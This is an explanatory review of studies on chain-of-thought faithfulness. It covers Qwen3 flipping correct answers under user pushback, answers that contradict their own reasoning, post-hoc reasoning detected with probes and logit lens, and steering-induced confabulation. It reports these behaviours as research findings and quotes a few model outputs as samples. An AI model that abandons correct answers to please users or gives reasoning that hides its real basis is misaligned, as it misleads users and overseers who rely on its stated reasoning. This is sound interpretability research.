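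The model Qwen3-32B was given a multiple-choice question about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. The options were (A) the back wall of the throat, (B) the underside of the tongue, (C) between two folds at the back of the mouth, and (D) all three sites. The model correctly chose C. When asked "Are you sure?", it reasoned that A was wrong and concluded "The answer is C", but then gave D in its visible reply, even though D includes the site in A.

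Li and colleagues examined the first round in which a previously correct model gave a wrong answer, which they call a flip. Another copy of Qwen3-32B read the reasoning without the question and judged which answer the reasoning reached. The researchers used 700 questions from each of three datasets: MT-Consistency (general knowledge), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects, with up to ten options) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics). Qwen3 can run with thinking on or off, so they could compare the two modes on the same questions.

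| Dataset | Thinking | Flip rate (%) | Number of first flips | Reasoning still right at the first flip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | On | 12.0 | 67 | 50.7 |
| MT-Consistency | Off | 30.1 | 179 | 12.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5 | 40 | 50.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1 | 82 | 14.6 |
| GSM8K | On | 4.3 | 25 | 32.0 |

With thinking on, the reasoning was still right in about half of the first flips on the two multiple-choice datasets, compared with 13 to 15 percent with it off. Li and colleagues conclude that thinking creates the gap between reasoning and answer. But thinking also cut the number of flips by more than half, and that drop accounts for most of the change in the share. Thinking produced somewhat more flips with correct reasoning, but it prevented many more in which the reasoning was wrong or reached no conclusion. The percentages correspond to a rise in flips with correct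 reasoning from 23 to 34 on MT-Consistency and from 12 to 20 on MMLU-Pro. The other flips fell from 156 to 33 on MT-Consistency and from 70 to 20 on MMLU-Pro.

Li and colleagues' explanation for the lower share on GSM8K is that the answer there is the number produced by the last step of the calculation, which leaves less room for the reasoning and the answer to differ. That share is based on only 25 flips, though. The shares also depend on the set-up. In an earlier version of the experiment, with the objections in a fixed order, the reasoning was still right in 69 percent of Qwen3-32B's flips with thinking on and 23 percent with it off. The share was higher with thinking on at all five sizes of Qwen3 tested, though the difference was only 14 percentage points for the smallest model.

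Li and colleagues suspect that the cause is a separate thinking stage rather than reasoning itself. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which also has such a stage, had correct reasoning in 9 of its 17 flips on MMLU-Pro (53 percent). Google's Gemma 4, which they ran without its thinking stage and told to reason in the visible reply, had correct reasoning in 2 of 9 (22 percent). This is weak evidence, because the flips are few and the models differ in many other ways. If they are right, a model may be less likely to contradict its reasoning when the reasoning leads straight into the answer than when it ends before the reply begins.

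The count of mismatches depends on the judge. GPT-4o reread 100 of the cases in which the reasoning seemed right but the answer was wrong. It agreed with the first judge about the reasoning's conclusion in 86, found a different conclusion in 1, and found no clear conclusion in 13. It found a clear conclusion in every case it reread where the reasoning and answer were both right, so some of the apparent mismatches probably come from reasoning that reached no clear conclusion. Both judges also read at most 6,000 characters of each piece of reasoning, so they could have missed a change of conclusion near the end of a longer one. This is a concern because reasoning models often settle on an answer only in their last few lines.

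### The correct letter was the likeliest

The researchers then measured what Qwen3-32B would have answered immediately after its reasoning. They added the opening of an answer at that point and read the probability of each option letter. In 80 cases where the reasoning was right but the model had given a wrong answer, the correct letter was the most probable one 84 percent of the time, with an average probability of 82 percent.

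Li and colleagues suggest that attention to a letter proposed by the user overrides the model's prediction before it answers. This can't be quite right as stated, because attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text, is part of how the model computes the probabilities. After that, the only step left is for the software to pick a letter. Either the software picked an improbable letter, or the probabilities were different when the model reached the letter in its actual reply.

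Random picking could explain more of this than it first appears to. When the correct letter has a probability of 82 percent, the software still picks another letter 18 percent of the time. The researchers selected these cases because the answer was a wrong letter, so unlucky picks would be overrepresented among them. Random picking is also compatible with the mismatches being concentrated in rounds where the user had named a wrong letter. The suggestion could raise that letter's probability from almost nothing to 10 or 20 percent, and the software would then pick it occasionally even though another letter remained more likely.

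The other possibility is that the text departed from the reasoning before the model gave its answer. A visible reply can contain several sentences before the answer, and these can contradict the reasoning, as in the Tunisia example from Xiong and colleagues. A measurement taken directly after the reasoning would miss this. Li and colleagues repeated their measurement after adding the model's own lead-in to its answer, and the correct letter was then the most probable in 86 percent of cases. If that lead-in included everything up to the letter, a change in the text can't be the main explanation. Replaying the exact text and sampling the letter many times would show how much of the mismatch was due to chance.

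Li and colleagues also applied the measurement to 197 cases in which the reasoning was wrong but the answer was right. The correct letter was the most probable in only 1.5 percent of them. So right after the reasoning, the model's prediction follows the reasoning whether or not the reasoning is correct. This supports the judge's reading of most cases and means that the reasoning strongly influenced the prediction at that point, but it doesn't identify what changed the answer later.

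### Rewriting the answer to fit the reasoning

Whenever the judge found that the reasoning and answer disagreed, Li and colleagues had the model write a new answer to match the letter its reasoning had reached. On MT-Consistency, this repair corrected 13 percent of the cases it was applied to and harmed 56 percent. On MMLU-Pro, it corrected 19 percent and harmed 35 percent. Final accuracy fell by 2.6 and 1.7 percentage points respectively, and the model flipped more often than before. On GSM8K, where mismatches were rare, accuracy hardly changed.

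Li and colleagues blame the content of the reasoning. After several objections, the reasoning includes both the user's preferred option and the correct one, and the model may copy the wrong letter when it writes the new answer. There is probably a second cause, because the repair runs on every mismatch, including those in which the answer is right and the reasoning is wrong. In those cases, a new answer that matches the reasoning will be wrong. The 197 cases of wrong reasoning with a right answer, against 80 of the reverse, suggest that these were the more common kind for Qwen3-32B under pushback. If so, the repair would have lowered accuracy even if every new answer had matched the reasoning.

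## Answers settled inside the model before the reasoning is written

A model can favor an answer before it writes any reasoning. It processes the whole question before writing its first word, and for an easy question that may be enough to settle on an answer. Reasoning written after the answer has settled is called post-hoc reasoning. In snowballing, the premature answer appears at the top of the reply, but here it exists only in the model's internal state. Researchers first looked for this early answer by altering the written reasoning. Later they learned to read it from activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

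### Tampering with the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning was about four sentences long per question. The researchers cut it off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same after one sentence as after four, the last three made no difference to it.

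The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Without reasoning, the model answered 82 to 96 percent of the science questions correctly, but only 28 percent of the algebra problems. An answer can also depend on reasoning that barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, which had the second-highest rate of changed answers, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point.

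In another test, the researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from it. In one problem, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four, so 7.2 percent of the population own at least four. After the researchers changed the 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent instead of its earlier 7.2. Mistakes changed the most answers on AQuA and LogiQA, as cutting the reasoning short had. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone doesn't explain why reasoning helps.

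An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. If the answer stays the same when part of the reasoning is removed, the model could do without the missing text, but it may still have used that text when it was there. When a mistake was planted instead, the model wrote its own continuation, so it could sometimes have corrected the mistake in writing and reached the same answer because of that reasoning.

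### The same answer to opposite questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, reversed the question rather than altering the reasoning. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no, and collected ten responses to each question.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 extra runs, often pointing out that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs, and many responses argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each answer agrees with the reasoning in its own response, so a check for mismatches would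 miss the problem, which appears only when someone compares the answers to the two questions.

The researchers called a pair of questions unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general bias towards yes or no on that type of question.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
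| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking, up to 64,000 tokens | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04 |

Earlier versions of the 2025 study gave rates of 3.2 to 19.6 percent. The rates fell after the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions, so those questions had caused some of the apparent unfaithfulness.

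Besides a lean towards no, another possible cause is that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls. Its written reasoning may then be faithful, but based on different facts. When Gemini 1.5 Pro compared two novels, it put *The Great Hunt* at over 800 pages in most responses to one question and at about 600 in all responses to the reversed question, which let it answer yes to both. But in a median of 18 percent of unfaithful pairs, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, so differences in recall can't explain the contradiction.

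Some of these pairs may contain real mismatches. Arcuschin and colleagues describe "answer flipping", in which the reasoning is sound but the final yes or no is reversed. It is unclear how common this is, because they call it one of the less prevalent patterns but, in their detailed figures, report it in 68.8 percent of GPT-4o mini's unfaithful pairs and 93.7 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Their printed example doesn't settle the matter, because Gemini 1.5 Pro concludes that one Syrian site is north of another and answers no when asked whether it is south, which is consistent.

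### Reading an answer from activations

At every layer, a model represents each token as a list of more than a thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict something from these numbers. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, used a linear probe to predict a model's final answer from its activations at the last token before its reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:".

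They first had the model answer 500 yes-or-no questions with reasoning. They averaged the activations at the colon for the questions it went on to answer yes, did the same for those it answered no, and subtracted one average from the other:

*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no).

The result, *w*, is a direction in the space of activations. To make a prediction for a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations at the colon point along *w*. Suppose each token had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for yes and (1, 2) for no. Then *w* is the difference, (2, −1). The probe would predict yes for activations of (4, 0), which point mostly along *w*, and no for (0, 3), which point away from it.

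The researchers scored the probes by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen yes question a higher score than a randomly chosen no question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

They tested five instruction-tuned models, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen 2.5, with up to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were to spot anachronisms, judge whether an action is socially acceptable, judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and check a conclusion about the order of several objects. The table gives the range across the five models, except for the accuracy gain, which is averaged over them.

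| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) | Answers changed by removing the reasoning (%) | Answers changed by misleading reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Social judgments | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

The models got 12 to 33 percent of the anachronism questions wrong after reasoning. The probe reached an AUC of 0.99 on these questions, which it could not have done by picking up only the correct answers, so it must have predicted most of the models' errors too. The early signal was much weaker on logical deduction, as we would expect if the models worked out those answers while writing.

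Reasoning can still change an answer that probes predict early. For the last column, GPT-5 made small edits to a model's correct reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. On anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect, these edits changed more than half of the answers in every model. On social judgments, most answers stayed the same and so contradicted the edited reasoning. These figures come from 50 questions per model and task, all of which the model had originally answered correctly.

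Arcuschin and colleagues trained a similar probe on Llama 3.3 70B to predict how often the model would answer yes to each type of question. The probe used activations from the prompt and accounted for about two thirds of the variation between question types that were not in its training data. This supports the view that the model leans towards yes or no before it writes its reasoning, but doesn't show that the lean causes the answers.

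### Steering a model to the other answer

To test whether the direction *w* affects the answer, Cox and colleagues used steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes. At each new token, they replaced the activations *x* in one layer with

*x* + *αw*,

where *α* sets the strength of the push. A positive *α* pushes towards yes and a negative one towards no. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer.

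Steering flipped the answer in more than half of cases. That figure means little alone, because strong enough steering in any direction damages the model, and a damaged model that guesses at yes-or-no questions is wrong half the time. The researchers therefore also steered with equal strength in random directions at right angles to *w*. Steering along *w* always flipped more answers than steering in random directions. The difference was clearest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which random steering affected less.

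Some of the steered models invented support for the new answer, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. In one puzzle, the golfer Mya finished below Ada, and Mel finished above Ada. When steered towards answering yes to whether Ada came first, Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote that "Mel finished above Ada, which means Ada finished above Mel". It concluded that Ada had beaten both and answered yes. The answer follows from the reasoning, but only because of the false claim that Ada finished above Mel.

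In other responses, the reasoning stayed true but the answer didn't follow from it, which the researchers call non-entailment. One question included the information that limes were the cheapest fruit at a stand, then asked whether it was plausible that they were. Gemma 2 2B, pushed towards no, wrote "We know limes are the cheapest" but answered that the statement was implausible. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, pushed towards yes, deduced that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, but then agreed that the sports car was the newest of the three. The researchers produced these mismatches on purpose.

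In a sample of 200 flipped responses, GPT-5-mini labeled 47 as confabulation (false premises), 40 as non-entailment (a conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises), 108 as both, and 5 as sound. When it sorted the same sample again, 81.5 percent of the labels stayed the same. Responses with both faults became more common as the push grew stronger, so many of them probably reflect damage to the model that wrote them rather than a conflict between its reasoning and a settled answer.

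Cox and colleagues argue that non-entailment shows that the answer bypasses the written reasoning. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because they kept steering the model while it wrote the answer. Steering may simply have made "No" more likely at that point, and the researchers acknowledge that they would have to stop steering before the answer to find out. Confabulation is harder to explain this way, since the false premise comes well before the answer. But steering could have changed what the model recalled or how it read the question, and the model would then have reasoned normally from that error. The steering direction does seem to have a broader meaning than the answer "No", since the words most closely associated with it in the anachronism task include "impossible".

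In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, the probes were much weaker on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC still exceeded 0.9. Even on that task, steering had hardly any more effect than random pushes. Researchers can therefore sometimes read an answer with a probe without being able to change it by steering. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes reasoning models rely more on what they write, but they tested only one.

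### The car-wash question

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) studied a wrong answer that models reach without the outside push used in these experiments. A user wants to wash a car and is 100 meters from a car wash. The user asks whether to walk or drive there. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

Jo collected 210 responses from Qwen3-8B, half of them with thinking on, under five sets of instructions. The model recommended walking in 194, driving (the correct answer) in 10 and neither in 6, so 95 percent of its recommendations were wrong. Telling it that the car was parked in the user's driveway didn't help much. Nine of the ten correct answers came with thinking on, but even then it recommended walking in 85 to 100 percent of sampled responses, depending on the instructions. In a first run, a limit of 1,024 tokens had cut off 31 responses before they reached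 an answer, which lowered the walking rate to as little as 45 percent and made thinking look more useful than it was. The improvement disappeared when Jo raised the limit to 4,096.

Jo says the reasoning is often sound and the answer ignores it, but the response Jo analyzes in detail doesn't quite fit that description. Its reasoning compares walking speed, weather and effort, and mentions where the car is only once, without following up. This reasoning implies walking, so the answer agrees with it and both are wrong.

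To test whether the model had settled on walking before it gave its recommendation, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For each of 22 responses, Jo asked the oracle whether the model was going to say walk or drive. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 responses that went on to recommend walking, compared with 17 percent of the time on activations from unrelated prompts.

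The oracle also gave "walk" for 5 of the 6 responses that were about to recommend driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning sometimes overrides it late. That is possible, but with so many wrong answers just before the recommendation, the oracle may be detecting something other than the model's decision. The unrelated prompts covered topics like philosophy and recipes, so the comparison can't distinguish a decision to walk from the presence of a question about a 100-meter trip. The oracle was also unreliable even when it had activations from the recommendation itself. It identified walking in 11 of 16 cases, and in only 2 of 16 when Jo asked the open question "What answer is this model going to give?" Jo calls the results preliminary. The behavioral finding is much better supported than the claim about when the model settles on an answer.

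### Where the reasoning does the work

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer throughout the thinking of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a probe that combines activations from many tokens, because a linear probe on single tokens did little better than chance. They also stopped the thinking at various points and made the model answer, and had another model report whether the thinking so far had reached an answer.

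On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe could predict the final answer well from the start, long before the reader could find one in the text. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek R1, the probe was at least 90 percent confident from the first step to the last. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek R1, it improved at almost the same rate as the reader's, which is expected if the model works out the answer in writing. For GPT-OSS-120B, the probe was still somewhat ahead of the reader.

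In one response, the reasoning overturned an early answer. The question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. DeepSeek R1 first favoured the option that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that option rose to 90 percent as the model considered the choices. At step 38, the reasoning identified the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. A researcher who had stopped reading at step 30 would have concluded that the answer was settled. Reconsiderations and similar turns were also about half as common per step in responses where the probe was confident throughout as in other responses, so they are probably not just stylistic.

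*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* examines whether text written after an answer has settled contributes anything, using nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems. It estimates when a model has committed to an answer with the logit lens, which takes activations from inside the model and applies the operation that normally turns the last layer's output into token probabilities. The study counts the model as committed if the correct answer's token gets a probability above 30 percent at the end of a reasoning step. It then checks whether the correct answer has already appeared in the text. If the lens shows the answer from step 2 but the text doesn't mention it until step 6, there is a timing gap at steps 2 to 5.

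The two measures agreed on 61.9 percent of steps. In 58.0 percent of the 168,302 gap events, the estimate barely moved while the model kept writing. The exact share depends on a rough measure. Its 30 percent threshold is below the 50 percent expected from guessing on a true-or-false question, although thresholds from 10 to 50 percent led to similar results. The estimate also follows only the correct answer, so it can't detect early commitment to a wrong one.

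Better evidence comes from changing the text. When the researchers replaced steps of this kind, accuracy stayed the same, while replacing neighboring or random steps lowered it. Cutting a response off at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. If the model had needed these steps, both changes should have lowered accuracy. The researchers also removed the direction of the answer's token from the activations, which changed whether the model was right in up to 55 percent of cases. This result is less informative because removing that direction directly makes the answer harder for the model to write.

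The study found that timing gaps tended to be larger where reasoning improved accuracy more, which seems to conflict with Cox and colleagues' finding that the early signal was weakest on the task where reasoning helped most. The study's correlation was moderate (−0.42 between agreement and benefit) and depended heavily on one set of planning problems. Both results could hold if a model needs its first steps to find the answer and then writes many more. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found roughly this pattern in GPT-OSS-20B on competition mathematics. Almost all responses began with no clear answer, many then moved straight to the final one, and the steps after that point seemed to have no influence on it.

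Post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, because a model that has already settled on an answer can give its real grounds for it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same with and without reasoning mostly when the model had a strong initial preference, and that unfaithful reasoning was more likely when the preference was weak.

An early answer causes a mismatch only if the model still gives it after reasoning toward a different one. This often happened on social judgments when GPT-5 had edited the reasoning. The mismatches that Li and colleagues recorded after user objections seem to have a different cause. If Qwen3-32B had kept a correct answer from the start, that answer should still have been the most probable one immediately after wrong reasoning, but it almost never was.

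## What next-token training asks for and what it leaves out

A language model gets most of its abilities from next-token prediction, in which training raises the probability that the model gives to each next token of existing text. For a text of tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, the loss, which is the number that training reduces, is

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. A term is zero if the model gave the true token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Developers first train a model this way on a vast body of text (pretraining) and then on example replies (supervised fine-tuning). The earlier tokens in each term come from the training text and not from the model's own output, as *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) notes for pretraining. This practice is called teacher forcing.

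Suppose a training example consists of a question *q*, reasoning *r* and an answer *a*. The loss on the response splits into two parts:

−log *p*(*r*, *a* | *q*) = −log *p*(*r* | *q*) − log *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*).

The first part scores how well the model predicts the example's reasoning, and the second scores how well it predicts the example's answer after that reasoning. Neither part checks whether the model's stated answer matches the one implied by reasoning it wrote itself. Training favors agreement only indirectly, because the reasoning helps the model predict the answer in examples where the reasoning and answer agree.

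The answer also makes up a tiny share of the loss. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a one-token answer in a 200-token response, that token adds −ln 0.6, or 0.511 nats, to the total loss. Raising the probability to 0.99 cuts this to 0.010, which lowers the average loss by 0.501 / 200, or about 0.0025 nats per token. If tokens are sampled in proportion to their probabilities, the same change reduces how often the model departs from the example's answer from 40 times in 100 to once in 100. Making every token a quarter of a percent likelier, for instance by going from 0.400 to 0.401, would lower the loss by the same amount.

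Training doesn't necessarily neglect the answer token. Much of the remaining loss comes from unpredictable choices, such as whether to write "so" or "therefore", and their effects on the model largely cancel out over many examples. An answer that always follows from the reasoning pushes the model in the same direction every time. But average loss is a poor guide to consistency, because two models with almost the same loss can have very different inconsistency rates.

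### A perfect predictor would be consistent

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, use the name "chain-rule-of-probability defense" for the main argument that the missing comparison does not explain mismatches by itself. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A model whose next-token probabilities were exactly right would therefore produce whole responses as often as they occur in the training text. If the answers in that text always follow from the reasoning, the model would give the implied answer a probability of 1 and never contradict itself.

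The same holds when the answer comes first. The perfect predictor would give an answer and then the kind of explanation people give for it. It would still repeat people's mistakes, so its answers would match its explanations but would not always be correct. But if 2 percent of the training responses contradicted themselves, 2 percent of its responses would too.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, turned this argument into a theorem. An energy-based model gives one score to a complete response, so it can mark down a response whose end contradicts its beginning. They proved that every such model has an exact next-token equivalent. In the equivalent, the score of a token *y* after a text *x* is

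*S*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*x*, *y*) + *V*(*x*, *y*),

where *u* is the token's own contribution and *V* sums up the scores of everything that could follow it. Suppose a response is "Yes" or "No" plus an explanation. "Yes" with a supporting explanation has a weight of 9, "No" with a supporting explanation has a weight of 1, and contradictory responses have almost none. The equivalent model must then open with "Yes" 90 percent of the time, so it has to take the possible explanations into account before it writes any of them.

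Blondel and colleagues also proved that training on the next-token loss and training on the score of the whole response have the same minimum, provided the model can represent any function. In experiments with models small enough for exact calculation, both kinds of training reached that minimum at nearly the same speed. They conclude that when teacher forcing fails, it is because the minimum is hard to reach, not because the objective is wrong.

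The work needed to compute *V* explicitly grows exponentially with the length of the response, and the model has to approximate it from the earlier text alone. Blondel and colleagues show that an imperfect model can differ from the ideal by at most twice the maximum length times the largest error in any token's score. For 200 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 4 nats, which would allow a model to always do something the ideal does only 2 percent of the time. Real models may do much better than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

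The perfect-predictor argument also covers only text like the training text. Suppose one model takes its answer from the reasoning, while another ignores the reasoning and recalculates from the question. After correct steps for 17 + 25, both give 42 a probability of 1, so both have zero loss on that token. They differ only after faulty steps. If the steps lead to 32, the first model answers 32, while the second answers 42 and contradicts the steps. If the training text has almost no faulty steps, the loss can't distinguish the two models.

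### What keeps real models from the ideal

A model that answers in its first token can do only a limited amount of computation before answering. If that isn't enough to work out the answer, the model reduces its loss most by spreading probability over the candidates, say 60 percent on yes and 40 percent on no. But the software that generates the text still has to pick one of them.

Answer-first examples make this situation common. Someone who writes "No, because …" has usually thought about the question already, but the text gives the conclusion before the reasons. A model trained on it has to predict "No" before any of that thinking appears in the text.

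Training text also has few examples of what to write after a wrong answer, because writers tend to delete their mistakes before publishing. The strongest evidence that this matters comes from Tsui, who followed up the finding that ordinary instruction-tuning data has almost no words that signal a correction. Fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples of errors and their corrections closed 76 percent of the gap between how well it corrected a user's errors and how well it corrected its own. Supervised fine-tuning ordinarily uses the next-token loss, so changing the examples closed most of the gap without a new objective.

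Tsui also found a direction in the activations of two model families that distinguishes an error in the model's own reply from the same error in a user's message. Steering along this direction made the models correct more of their own errors. The models had apparently learned to treat the two kinds of text differently, which makes sense if the replies in their training data rarely needed correcting. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that most work in this area improves self-correction without explaining why writing a token makes an error in it harder for the model to detect.

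The fourth obstacle is that a model in use has to continue from its own tokens, including bad ones picked by chance. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* that teacher forcing never teaches a model to handle errors that build up this way. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the usual arithmetic. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

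This calculation exaggerates the danger for ordinary prose because it counts every departure from a single correct response as an error. Most responses have many acceptable wordings, and a model can sometimes recover from a wrong step. But if the answer is a single token, one unlucky sample is enough to make it contradict the reasoning. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that the calculation assumes the model has learned good next-token probabilities, and they show that teacher forcing can fail to teach these on some path-finding problems.

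### How defending an answer hides the error

A simple model of answer-first replies illustrates how these obstacles affect mismatches and wrong answers differently. Suppose a model's opening answer to yes-or-no questions is wrong 40 percent of the time. With probability *s*, the explanation supports the opening answer whatever the facts. Otherwise, the model reasons from scratch and reaches the right answer 90 percent of the time, whether or not its opening answer was right.

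Fresh reasoning contradicts the opening when the opening is wrong and the reasoning right, or the other way round. The chance of this is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42,

so the inconsistency rate is 0.42(1 − *s*). If the explanation defends the opening 80 percent of the time, the rate is 8.4 percent. At *s* = 1 mismatches vanish, yet 40 percent of the answers are still wrong. The explanations have become worse too. Without any defending, 90 percent of them reach the right answer, but this falls to 66 percent at *s* = 0.8 and 60 percent at *s* = 1.

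A lower inconsistency rate can also reflect a real improvement. If the opening were wrong only 10 percent of the time, the rate at *s* = 0.8 would be 3.6 percent. The rate alone isn't enough to tell which change happened. Next-token training on answer-first text can both improve the opening answer and raise *s*. It raises *s* because the explanation in such text nearly always supports the answer above it, even when the author is mistaken.

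The real rate would probably be lower than the formula gives for the same error rates. Questions that produce a wrong opening are likely to be harder than average, so fresh reasoning would repeat the mistake more often.

### Mismatches that appear during learning

A model can pass through a period of mismatches even if every example in its training data is consistent. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities. The models had 12 layers and learned four tasks:

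- comparison: name the entity with the highest or lowest value of some attribute, such as height
- sorting: put several entities in order of that value
- intersection: find the one entity that meets several conditions
- composition: follow a chain of relations, for instance from a person to an employer, then to the employer's city

For each task, one model learned to give only the answer, and another learned to write a trace first. In the comparison task, the trace gave each entity's value. The models saw the individual facts about every entity but practiced the tasks on only 90 percent of the entities, and the researchers tested them on the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after 200,000 training steps with the largest training set.

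| Task | Answer, no trace | Answer, with trace | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of 3 entities | 91 | 96 | 95 |
| Sorting of 3 entities | 18 | 92 | 99 |
| Composition of 2 relations | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Intersection of 2 conditions | 0 | 1 | 93 |

Accuracy on comparison and sorting rose along an S-shaped curve. Pengmei and colleagues fitted it with

accuracy(*t*) = *A* / (1 + exp(−*k*(log₁₀ *t* − log₁₀ *t*₀))),

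where *t* is the number of training steps, *A* the highest accuracy the curve approaches, *k* its steepness and *t*₀ the step at which it is halfway there. With the smallest training set, the models that wrote traces for three-way comparisons reached the halfway point after about 16,000 steps when the task was to find the maximum. The fitted curve gives 47 percent accuracy at that point, 80 percent after 32,000 steps and a ceiling of 94 percent. Without traces, the halfway point came at 120,000 steps and the ceiling was 60 percent.

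The researchers then measured the share of responses with a right answer but a wrong trace, which they call the unfaithfulness gap. The gap was near zero at the start of training, rose to a peak, then shrank as the traces came to fit the answers. On harder versions of the tasks, the peak was higher and the gap closed later. They interpret this as a phase in which the model has found a shortcut to the answer but doesn't yet follow the trace.

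Some of this pattern would occur even if the model used no shortcut. Suppose the trace and the answer each had a probability *p* of being right, independently of each other. The share of responses with a right answer and a wrong trace would then be *p*(1 − *p*). As *p* rose from 0 to 1 during training, this share would rise from zero to 25 percent, at *p* = 1/2, and then fall back to zero. A model that picks one of three entities at random is also right a third of the time, whatever its trace contains. The researchers also found that traces became accurate sooner than answers, which is some evidence against the idea that the model learns the answers first.

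The gap also differs from an inconsistency rate. The trace has to match the expected one exactly, so a response with one slightly wrong height counts towards the gap even if the heights still imply the right answer. On sorting, a partly correct order earned partial credit in the answer score but none in the count of fully correct responses, which widened the gap further.

Intersection produced a lasting mismatch in the opposite direction. When the trace listed the entities that met each condition, the lists were right in 100 percent of tests, but the model named the entity common to all of them in only 1 percent. The unfaithfulness gap doesn't capture this failure because it counts only correct answers. The same model got every question about familiar entities right, so the training examples provided little further signal. Low loss on familiar material didn't guarantee that the model's answers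 would follow from its reasoning on new material.

### Four ways for an answer to depend on the text

The loss doesn't specify how a model arrives at its answer, so the answer may depend on the reasoning, on the rest of the prompt, on both or on neither. Bao and colleagues tested which of these applied to models from 2023. They gave the models reasoning that was correct or contained random errors, and checked whether accuracy changed. Then they kept the reasoning fixed and either reworded the instructions or added a hint that favored a wrong answer. The table shows how they classified GPT-3.5-Turbo on six tasks, three in arithmetic and three in logic.

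| Structure | The answer depends on | Tasks | Consistency errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | The reasoning | GSM8K, FOLIO | 0, 12.5 |
| Common cause | The instructions | Addition | 64.8 |
| Full connection | Both | Multiplication, ProofWriter, LogiQA | 44.4, 28.0, 12.5 |
| Isolation | Neither | None | – |

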